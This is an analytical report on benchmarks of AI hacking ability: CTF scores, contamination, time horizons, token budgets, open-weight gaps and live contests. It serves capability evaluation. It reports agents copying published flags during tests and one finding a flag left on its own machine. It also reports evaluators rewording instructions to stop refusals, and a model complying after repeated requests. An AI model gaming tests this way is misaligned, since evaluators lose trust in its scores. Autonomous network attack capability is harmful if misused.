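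These figures are generous because they count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in any of 12 attempts. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and calculated pass@12 from those runs. Under the usual formula, a challenge that the model solves in only 1 of the 16 runs counts as 0.75 of a success, and one that it solves in 4 runs counts as almost a full success. A model could therefore score 68 per cent while failing most of its individual attempts. OpenAI also acknowledges that its confidence intervals for pass@1 leave out the uncertainty from the choice of challenges, which can make the intervals too narrow.

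The tiers separate models less well than one would expect from their names. In OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, the collegiate and professional scores are the same. Either the professional challenges were no harder for this model, or the samples were too small to show a difference. o3's scores on these two tiers differ by nine points. The high-school tier is easier for all three models with published figures, but OpenAI had waived the requirement for several exploitation steps in that tier, which would make it easier regardless of who the challenges were written for.

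In July 2025 OpenAI replaced many of the challenges, adding more recent ones, balancing the categories across the tiers and removing tasks that were trivial or did not test anything useful. Models scored roughly 30 to 50 per cent lower on the new set. If that is a relative fall and applies to every tier, o3's collegiate score would have dropped from 68 per cent to between 34 and 48 per cent with no change in the model. Readers therefore need to know the date of the test set, as well as the name of the model, to interpret a collegiate score from OpenAI.

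A month later OpenAI dropped the high-school tier because, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the challenges had become too easy to provide a meaningful signal about cybersecurity risk. By the time of GPT-5.2-Codex, a later coding model, OpenAI listed a CTF evaluation at professional level only, probably because the collegiate tier had also become too easy.

Scores on Cybench rose over the same period, from 17.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in CAIBench in 2025. The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardened company network in 2026 would presumably solve almost all of the university challenges and most of the professional ones. A CTF score shows little about models at that level except that they have passed the student stage.

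### Which kinds of challenge lasted longest

Language models learned to solve web challenges earlier than multi-step binary exploitation and harder reverse engineering. The evidence for this order is strongest from 2025 onwards. In the 2024 NYU results, GPT-4 did best at reverse engineering, Claude 3 solved more challenges in cryptography than in any other category, and GPT-3.5 solved as many miscellaneous challenges as reverse engineering ones. No model solved more than five challenges in any category, which is too few to rank the categories by difficulty.

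By March 2025 the differences were larger. On Anthropic's own challenges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved most of the web tasks, fewer than half of the binary-exploitation tasks and none of the reverse-engineering tasks. The number of challenges is still small, but a separate test of other models also points to binary exploitation as a weakness. In Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models each solved one or two of 12 private binary-exploitation challenges, and the ones they solved were all easy.

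Meta reports that the models lost control of multi-step attacks, guessed where they should have used a debugger, and could not develop techniques beyond widely documented ones. The last problem would also explain why a challenge's category is a poor guide to its difficulty. It fits Macaulay and colleagues' observation that models do best on the common, well-documented types of binary exploitation. Cryptography has a similar range, from simple ciphers to tasks like Robust CBC. The challenges that lasted seem to require the solver to combine steps or ideas that no single write-up contains.

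### Open-weight models near the university tier

The strongest models perform above university level, and smaller models that anyone can download are close to it. One example is Code World Model (CWM), Meta's open-weight model for programming, which has 32 billion parameters and is small compared with the leading models. Meta compared it with three larger open-weight models from 2025. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes per task and could use only a command line and Python.

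Meta reports the Cybench results as percentages for easy, medium and hard tasks. Converted to numbers of tasks, they look like this.

| Model | Easy (14) | Medium (18) | Hard (8) | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 (27.5%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 (25%) |
| CWM | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 (25%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 (17.5%) |

Three of the models solved a higher percentage of hard tasks than of medium ones. Meta takes this as a sign that difficulty labels based on human speed do not always match how difficult tasks are for models. This is plausible, but each of these three models solved only one hard task. Human speed is still a useful predictor, since every model solved at least six of the 14 easy tasks and no more than three of the other 26.

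The best available reference point for "undergraduate level" is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about a third of Cybench within five attempts when Anthropic used the phrase. Gpt-oss-120b solved 27.5 per cent of the 40 tasks within ten attempts, and CWM solved one task fewer. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for gpt-oss-120b's score runs from 16 to 43 per cent, which includes a third. Both models had twice as many attempts as Claude and were probably still somewhat weaker, but they were at a similar level.

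gpt-oss-120b did better in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that it came second to o3 on the collegiate tier among the models compared. The model can run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI also trained an experimental version, cybermax, to find out how far an attacker could improve the model's hacking skill. Cybermax came within three percentage points of o3 on the professional tier. That result depended on OpenAI's training methods, and an ordinary attacker might not match it.

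The comparison models in Meta's May 2026 report are all open-weight and date from 2025. Its low Cybench scores describe this one group of models in a simple agent, which is too narrow to support its conclusion that "frontier" models remain limited at professional-level challenges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already done far better on Cybench with a single attempt at each task, and newer open-weight models may also do better.

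In this group too, practical skill depended on more than knowledge. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, at 70.5 per cent, but lowest on Cybench. Gpt-oss-120b had the lowest knowledge score, 61.4 per cent, but solved the most Cybench tasks.

The models also struggled with longer tasks. Meta gave them ten practice machines from Hack The Box, an online platform where people learn to attack systems legally. It told the models which types of vulnerability were present and listed the intermediate steps. If a model failed a step, Meta supplied the result so it could try the next one. None of the four models fully compromised a machine, although they completed between 41 and 54 per cent of the steps on average. A model can therefore perform near the university tier on separate puzzles and still fail to complete an attack on a practice machine.

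### Memorised and looked-up solutions

Contamination is a particular risk for these benchmarks because contest organisers often publish challenges together with detailed write-ups. The CSAW results provide some evidence of it. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude 3 scored above the median human team in the 2022 final but got no points in the 2023 events, which took place after its training data ended. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring in the 2023 qualifying round but in neither 2022 event. All these totals come from a handful of solved challenges, so chance could produce both patterns.

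Cybench uses recent tasks to limit the influence of memorised solutions. Nearly all the successful runs in its first tests were on tasks that organisers released after the model's training data ended. The exceptions were one guided success by GPT-4o and the results of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024. For the other models, memorised solutions had little or no influence on the scores.

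That protection lasted only as long as the tasks were new. The training data for gpt-oss-120b runs to June 2024, after most or all of the Cybench contests had ended, and the same is true of any model trained on later data. A high Cybench score from 2025 or 2026 may therefore partly reflect memory of the tasks, which most of the first results did not.

The usual safeguard against contamination is to use private challenges, as AISI and Anthropic both did. Meta's four models solved 8 to 17 per cent of its 12 private binary-exploitation tasks, compared with 17.5 to 27.5 per cent of Cybench. But the private tasks all belong to a difficult category, so the lower scores are not evidence of contamination. A convincing comparison would need public and private tasks of the same type and difficulty, in larger numbers than AISI had.

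Developers can also contaminate a test deliberately. OpenAI included the high-school and collegiate challenges in cybermax's training to make the model as capable as possible. It then left cybermax out of its collegiate results and used the professional tier to measure the effect.

A related problem is that agents with web access can find a solution during the test. OpenAI discussed this in the February 2025 system card for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. Sometimes the agent opened a published solution and copied the flag, which is easy to detect. In other attempts it found part of a write-up or the challenge's source code, and it was harder to tell how much this had helped. OpenAI did not count it as contamination when an agent looked for a solution and found write-ups of other challenges, which human players regularly learn from.

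OpenAI responded by blocking websites that contain answers, building classifiers to estimate the effect of browsing, and writing unpublished tests. For o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent, it reported only CTF results without browsing. This prevents the models from copying flags from the web, but also from consulting documentation that a human player would normally use. The reported figures may therefore underestimate how well an agent would perform with legitimate use of the web.

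A contaminated score can still show that a model is below a risk threshold, because copied answers can only raise the score. OpenAI counted every attempt by its deep research model, including those in which browsing had exposed the answer, and found that the model remained below its threshold for high cybersecurity risk. The model's true level therefore had to be below the threshold too. If the inflated score had crossed the threshold, the test could not have shown whether the true level was also above it.

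Web access did not always help. When Zhang and colleagues added a search tool to the Cybench agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5 to 20 per cent and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5 to 15 per cent, a difference of one task in each case.

### Faulty tasks, refusals and weak agents

Scores can also be too low, because a challenge may be impossible to solve if a server does not start or a file is missing. Old CTF challenges are especially likely to break, since they can depend on software versions no longer in use. This is one reason Shao and colleagues released only 200 of the 568 challenges they had collected. Even after this screening, failed connections to the challenge accounted for between 4 and 11 per cent of the failures of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.

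Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task and run the scripts automatically to confirm that the tasks remain solvable. OpenAI repaired or updated fewer than 10 per cent of its challenges before testing o3-mini, and it warns that the earlier models' scores in the same system card come from older versions of the challenges. Faults on this scale would not explain why o3-mini failed about four-fifths of the collegiate challenges, but they matter more when a model can solve nearly every task. If 5 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the others scores 95 per cent, and an evaluator may mistake the missing 5 per cent for a limit of the model's skill.

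Some benchmark faults raise scores. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once found a flag because the flag was on the same machine as the agent. Cybench's grader would count this as a success, since it awards the point whenever the real flag appears in a command's output. The dummy flags in the local files reduce this risk, as long as the real flag is only on the server.

Refusals are harder to interpret because a model that declines to attack anything scores zero, whatever it is able to do. Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals in their first trials and changed the instructions to tell the model that it was a security expert taking part in an assessment. After that, only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused on ethical grounds, and they did so rarely. Shao and colleagues saw no such refusals on the CSAW challenges.

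Meta also noticed what it calls soft refusals, in which gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a general strategy for a challenge but did not carry it out. Meta suggests this may have contributed to the model's score of zero on the hard Cybench tasks. It did not retrain any of the models to remove such behaviour, whereas OpenAI tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it has trained not to refuse.

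Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A score that counts refusals as failures describes what a person would get from the model on the developer's website. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so for gpt-oss-120b or CWM the score that excludes refusals is more relevant.

Weak agents are probably the largest source of underestimates. The first Cybench agent kept only three steps in memory and was limited to 15. Changing the tools changed the results. With three attempts per task, switching from the standard agent to one with a more flexible terminal lowered GPT-4o's score from 17.5 to 10 per cent but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 17.5 to 20 per cent. In the guided version, the same terminal raised Claude's score from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and Claude solved a task that had taken the first human team more than two hours. The effect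 was larger on InterCode-CTF, where Ji and colleagues nearly doubled their agent's score by improving its tools and reference material.

Meta defends its simple agent as treating all models alike. It also found that successful attempts usually ended well before the 15-minute limit, so more time would have made little difference. But it accepts that an agent with specialised tools, memory and planning might have solved more. OpenAI describes its own CTF scores as likely lower bounds for the same reason, but this is true only if the models have not memorised the challenges, all of which are public.

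## Task suites graded by human experience and working time

A label such as "collegiate" depends on whom a contest organiser or in-house expert had in mind. AISI has since adopted two measures of difficulty that do not rely on a comparison with students: the experience a person would need to solve a task, and the time an expert would take to finish it.

### Levels of experience

AISI sorts its private suite of "narrow" tasks into four levels. These tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. The table shows the levels as of July 2026, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The counts cover the 70 of the suite's 96 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

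| Level | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1 to 3 years of security experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

The definition of "apprentice" has varied. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, defines apprentice tasks as those that need less than one year of experience. The results for 2023 to 2025 come from that report, so they use this lower threshold.

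In late 2023 the best models completed apprentice tasks in under 9 per cent of attempts. The rate was just over 10 per cent in early 2024, around the time AISI found that models struggled with university CTFs. It reached about 50 per cent in 2025. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

A model can solve a task meant for people with ten years' experience and still fail half the time at apprentice tasks, which are meant for beginners. This is partly because the two results are measured differently. The 50 per cent is an average over all the apprentice tasks, whereas a single success is enough to say that a model has completed an expert task. If a model solves one of eight expert tasks in two out of ten attempts and never solves the other seven, it has completed an expert-level task, but its average at that level is 0.2/8, or 2.5 per cent.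 The apprentice average also doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. A model scores 50 per cent if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, or if it solves every task in half of its attempts.

The tasks that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models, as AISI acknowledges in its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Years of experience partly measure how long a person takes to acquire knowledge that a model may already have from training, as with the Cisco exams. A model may solve an expert task that depends on an obscure but well-documented fact, yet fail an apprentice task that requires patient exploration of an unfamiliar program.

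By April 2026 models were completing most expert tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports average success rates at this level of 71.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The difference is too small to rank the two models, because the level has so few tasks that each is worth 12.5 percentage points in the 70-task set.

AISI does not equate apprentice level with undergraduate level, and the definitions provide no way to match the two. Someone finishing a computer science degree may have no security experience or may have played CTFs every week for three years. AISI's levels and the student labels both describe who the tasks suit, not how a measured group scored. Anthropic's "undergraduate" verdict of March 2025 and AISI's 50 per cent figure for the same year are therefore separate judgements about different tasks.

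### From success rates to a time horizon

AISI's experience scale has only four levels, and the distance between adjacent levels has no clear meaning. Working time gives a finer scale. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, developed a way to summarise a model's success rates as a single length of time, called the time horizon. Several researchers have since applied this method to hacking.

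The evaluator first measures or estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then runs the model on all the tasks and records its successes and failures. The next step is to fit a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a human t minutes:

p = σ(α − β·log₂ t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter α represents the model's overall ability, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Because t enters through a base-2 logarithm, each doubling of the task's length lowers the number inside the brackets by β. The evaluator chooses the α and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable.

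To find the horizon for a given success rate, one solves the equation for t. Undoing the logistic function gives the logarithm of the odds:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log₂ t

At a success rate of 50 per cent the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so log₂ t = α/β and the 50 per cent horizon is t₅₀ = 2^(α/β). At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.386. Solving again gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/β)

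For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, 1.386/0.6 is 2.31 and 2^2.31 is almost 5, so the 80 per cent horizon is about 60/5 = 12 minutes. The same curve predicts the following success rates.

| Human working time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

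This model fails one in seven attempts at tasks that take an expert under eight minutes and succeeds in one in seven at tasks that take an expert a full working day. One would expect a curve this shallow to produce the overlap between AISI's apprentice and expert results. If the slope were steeper, at β = 1.2, a model with the same 50 per cent horizon of an hour would have an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. A horizon therefore means little without its success rate.

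The time horizon measures a task's length by how long it would take a human. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. AISI thought a human expert could spend about 12 hours on it, so it counts as a success on a 12-hour task.

Evaluators measure progress by fitting a second curve to the horizons of the best models at successive release dates. If the horizon grows exponentially, after d months it is H₀ × 2^(d/T), where H₀ is the starting value and T is the doubling time in months. A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 5.9.

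### AISI's estimates

AISI assigns a human completion time to every task in its narrow suite. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI limits each attempt by a model to 2.5 million tokens. It estimates that, within this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite. If β were 0.6, as in the example above, the 50 per cent horizon would be about 80 minutes.

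In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at about 8 months, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as an upper bound. The 50 per cent horizon grew from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80 per cent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

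AISI describes the change from 8 to 4.7 months as an acceleration. The change in success rate cannot explain it, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50 and 80 per cent. But some of the difference may come from the choice of period and from better timing. The later estimate starts in late 2024, so it leaves out the slower progress of earlier models, and the earlier trend relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Leaving out any single model keeps the later figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

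Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted the token limit.

With results this good, there are too few failures to show clearly where the logistic curve starts to fall. If a model completed every task, raising α would always improve the fit, and the estimated horizon would grow without limit. This is partly why AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit and a simple scaffold. Without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons at all. Even with the limit, the two models' ranges are very wide at the upper end, and AISI has few timed human attempts at the six longest tasks. It says it cannot yet tell whether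 these models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Independent estimates

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gave an early independent estimate by applying METR's method to five hacking benchmarks, whose tasks take humans from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50 per cent horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every 5 months.

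At the same success rate and around the same date, AISI's figure was more than an hour. One likely reason is that Peters relied heavily on Cybench's first-solve times, which come from the fastest team in a contest. When a reader raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for such low horizons. In a follow-up note, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), he also listed using a single attempt per task as a limitation.

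Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task takes an expert c times as long as the evaluator's estimate t, the corrected log time is log₂(ct) = log₂ c + log₂ t. The added term is constant, so every model's horizon is multiplied by c and the doubling time stays the same. This no longer holds if c is larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible in Peters's data because the short and long tasks came from different benchmarks.

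Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, addressed the timing problem by having ten offensive security professionals calibrate the time estimates for its 291 tasks. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 452* that the 50 per cent horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Lyptus found that horizons have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Both models were above the trend.

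| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | About five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | From 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus | From 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, software tasks | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

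The last row is AISI's own calculation from METR's results on programming, without Mythos Preview. With that model the figure is 4 months.

The doubling-time estimates that start in 2024 or later range from 4.2 to 5.7 months, although the organisations used different tasks and different human completion times. This is fairly good evidence that the doubling time since 2024 has been a matter of months. However, the estimates are not fully independent, because all the studies use METR's method and test many of the same models. Lyptus and Peters also drew on public benchmarks, which for Lyptus included InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. Contamination of those benchmarks could make progress look faster than it was, but AISI's private suite is less exposed to contamination and gives a similar result.

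The horizons themselves vary more between studies, from minutes to hours for models released less than a year apart. A reader cannot convert one study's horizon into another's without knowing how each study obtained its human completion times.

### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was making progress. Until recently this made little difference, because most models got stuck well before the limit. They lost track of what they had tried or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mainly cost more money.

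AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether this was still true by running models released through November 2025 on private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and reading the result. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed the history of each attempt to fit in their limited memory, so that they could use such a large budget.

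According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models also benefited from larger budgets, but less than recent ones.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding between 5 and 6 points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the doubling from 25 million to 50 million takes 25 million.

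The token budget can have a large effect on a model's horizon. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the same model's horizon was 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. That increase equals about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate since 2024.

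A fixed token limit makes models easier to compare, but it probably also makes progress look slower. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the limit understates their ability more than that of older models. AISI's horizon tests allow 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than a long attack can use. In AISI's December 2026 test on a hardened company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

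Most attempts at narrow tasks are much cheaper. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost around $10 and every run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones. A full evaluation is expensive because reliable estimates need many tasks and many repeats.

Irregular proposes choosing the budget per attempt that gives the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that ten attempts at $5 each produce one success, so the cost per success is $50. At $10 each, five attempts succeed and the cost per success falls to $20. At $30 each, only six succeed and it rises back to $50, because most of the extra money is spent on attempts that had already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success also fell and then rose with budget on their difficult tasks.

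The experiment had enough runs to show that larger token budgets help, but too few to give exact success rates. AISI also cannot fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. METR's results suggest that extra tokens do not help in the same way on some software engineering tasks, so the finding may be specific to hacking.

### Scaffolds

AISI also measured how much a better scaffold helps. Over two weeks, its engineers improved the agent's command-line tool, rewrote the agent's instructions to include information on common attack patterns, and changed its structure to suit longer tasks. With the same underlying model and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the new agent's success rate was nearly 10 percentage points higher than that of their previous best agent.

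The new agent also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as an unoptimised scaffold to succeed in 25 per cent of attempts. This is a nearly eightfold difference, or about three doublings of the token budget.

The 10-point gain may be slightly overstated. The main text of the *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports the gain on AISI's development set, but the caption to the results describes that set as a separate group of tasks on which the engineers tuned the agent. If they tuned and tested the agent on the same tasks, part of the gain would come from fitting it to them.

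Macaulay and colleagues ranked scaffolds above new model generations for raising scores, but AISI started from an agent that already worked. AISI's gain from scaffolding was much smaller than the rise from about 10 to 50 per cent on apprentice tasks between early 2024 and 2025, and better models probably account for most of that rise.

### How far open-weight models are behind

The models best at hacking have so far been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. To measure how far open-weight models lag, AISI finds a closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two release dates. In July 2026 it estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

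The lower end of the range comes from the narrow tasks, on which each model had five attempts. The prices in the table are averages over tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Gap | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $12.50 | $0.28 |

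The comparison held when AISI repeated it with 50 million tokens and all 96 tasks. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 at each of the four experience levels. Lyptus's estimate for an earlier model, GLM-5, was similar at 5.7 months.

The upper end of the 4-to-7-month estimate comes from AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the networks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the strongest models even then, so DeepSeek's gap there was longer than seven months. The estimate describes the best open-weight model of the time, and a typical one would be further behind.

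Judging the difference in ability from a gap in months also requires knowing how fast the leading models are improving. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the closed models' horizon is 1.8 times as long at a gap of 4 months and 2.8 times as long at a gap of 7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved well above that trend by the time GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so GLM-5.2 was probably further behind the best closed models than these ratios. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

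AISI did not adapt its agent to the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals had almost no effect. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, usually in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeated attempts. The gap matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have before anyone can run a model of a given level without the developer's controls.

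### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August.

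ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to develop an exploit for it. The benchmark records how far the model gets, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which means running any program the attacker chooses.

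| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports GLM-5.2's result of zero. Kimi K3 completed none of the exploits, so its score of 32 per cent evidently reflects progress on the earlier stages. A result of zero on 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9 per cent (Wilson interval), which is still far below the leading models' rate.

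Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to do so and gives it initial access. How far it trails the best closed models depends heavily on the measure. Its first success came about three months after that of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete this network, which AISI reported in April. It was further behind in reliability, since the best closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts, and it had not reached their level in exploit development.

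The two institutes also place models on a common scale of hacking ability, using a statistical method related to the logistic curve above. A 400-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points higher would solve about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others' because it is based only on ExploitBench, while the other models were also tested in other areas of security.

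UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full capability. The public versions have safeguards that may block the same requests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the network. The practical difference between the models as released may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest.

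## Live contests against students and professionals

Unlike most of the tests described so far, a live contest gives people and models the same tasks at the same time. It ranks them all on one scoreboard. The tasks are usually new, which avoids the contamination that can affect benchmarks built from old contests. The deadline also leaves engineers little time to tune an agent to the tasks. Anthropic gave these reasons for entering Claude in seven contests in 2025. Two were collegiate defence contests, which test a different skill, and the other five were CTFs.

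### Anthropic's entries in 2025

| Contest | Intended field | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF, March | High-school students, but open to all | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human, March | AI agents and an open human field | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Experts | 0 | No score |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | Experts | 0 | No score |
| Airbnb, June | Invited teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

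Anthropic does not say which version of Claude it entered in each contest. The first two contests took place in the same month as Anthropic's "undergraduate" verdict. Within about five weeks, Claude beat 97 per cent of the teams in a school contest and failed every challenge in two expert ones. University level lies somewhere in the wide range between these results. At PlaidCTF, one of the expert contests, about 70 per cent of the teams that entered also solved nothing.

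The amount of human help varied. Claude progressed most slowly during the part of picoCTF when a researcher copied the challenges into its chat window by hand. It did much better when it could use the security tools in Kali Linux directly. In the Hack The Box contest, several copies of Claude worked on different challenges without help while the researcher in charge was moving house.

The picoCTF result was clearly better than the previous year's. The agent built by Ji and colleagues solved 19 of 46 challenges from 2024 and placed in the top 23.6 per cent of teams. The challenges, models and agents all differed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the models alone.

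### What a rank measures

Claude's 297th place puts it in the top 2.8 per cent of the 10,460 picoCTF teams, or the top 4.5 per cent of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one challenge. Which teams are counted matters more in other contests. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report on two Hack The Box contests, the AI vs Human contest that Claude entered and Cyber Apocalypse, a large annual event. Their organisation, Palisade Research, invited outside teams to enter agents in both for prize money. Later that year, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three demanding contests, including the qualifier for ASIS CTF, and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025).

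| Contest | Entry | Place | Among registered teams | Among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picoCTF 2025 | Claude | 297th | Top 2.8% | Top 4.5% |
| AI vs Human | CAI | 20th | Top 5.0% | Top 12.7% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 859th | Top 10.6% | Top 21.5% |
| ASIS qualifier | GPT-5 | 25th | Top 3.5% | Top 6.8% |

CAI is an agent from the security company Alias Robotics. Petrov and Volkov use registered teams in their headline figures, while Reworr and colleagues use active ones. Active teams are usually the better reference group, because many registered teams may never have opened a challenge. But excluding every team that scored zero also excludes beginners who tried and failed, which makes the human field look stronger than it was.

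An entrant can rank high after solving few challenges. GPT-5 solved ten across its three contests and placed in roughly the top tenth of active teams each time. In the ASIS qualifier, it finished one place behind a team ranked third in the world, but that team probably had not made a full effort, so the result does not show that GPT-5 was nearly as good.

GPT-5 also had some human help. The researchers pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent, and they showed the model the error message when a solution failed. Even so, some of the challenges it solved were hard. One, called "Empties", used a signature scheme written for the contest, and only 32 of the 368 active teams solved it. GPT-5 found that the random noise protecting the secret key was slightly uneven and recovered the key statistically in 35 minutes. The median successful human team submitted its answer almost six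 hours after the challenge appeared, though it may have spent much of that time on other challenges. A few months earlier, Claude had solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. These were different contests, but the results suggest that models improved during 2025.

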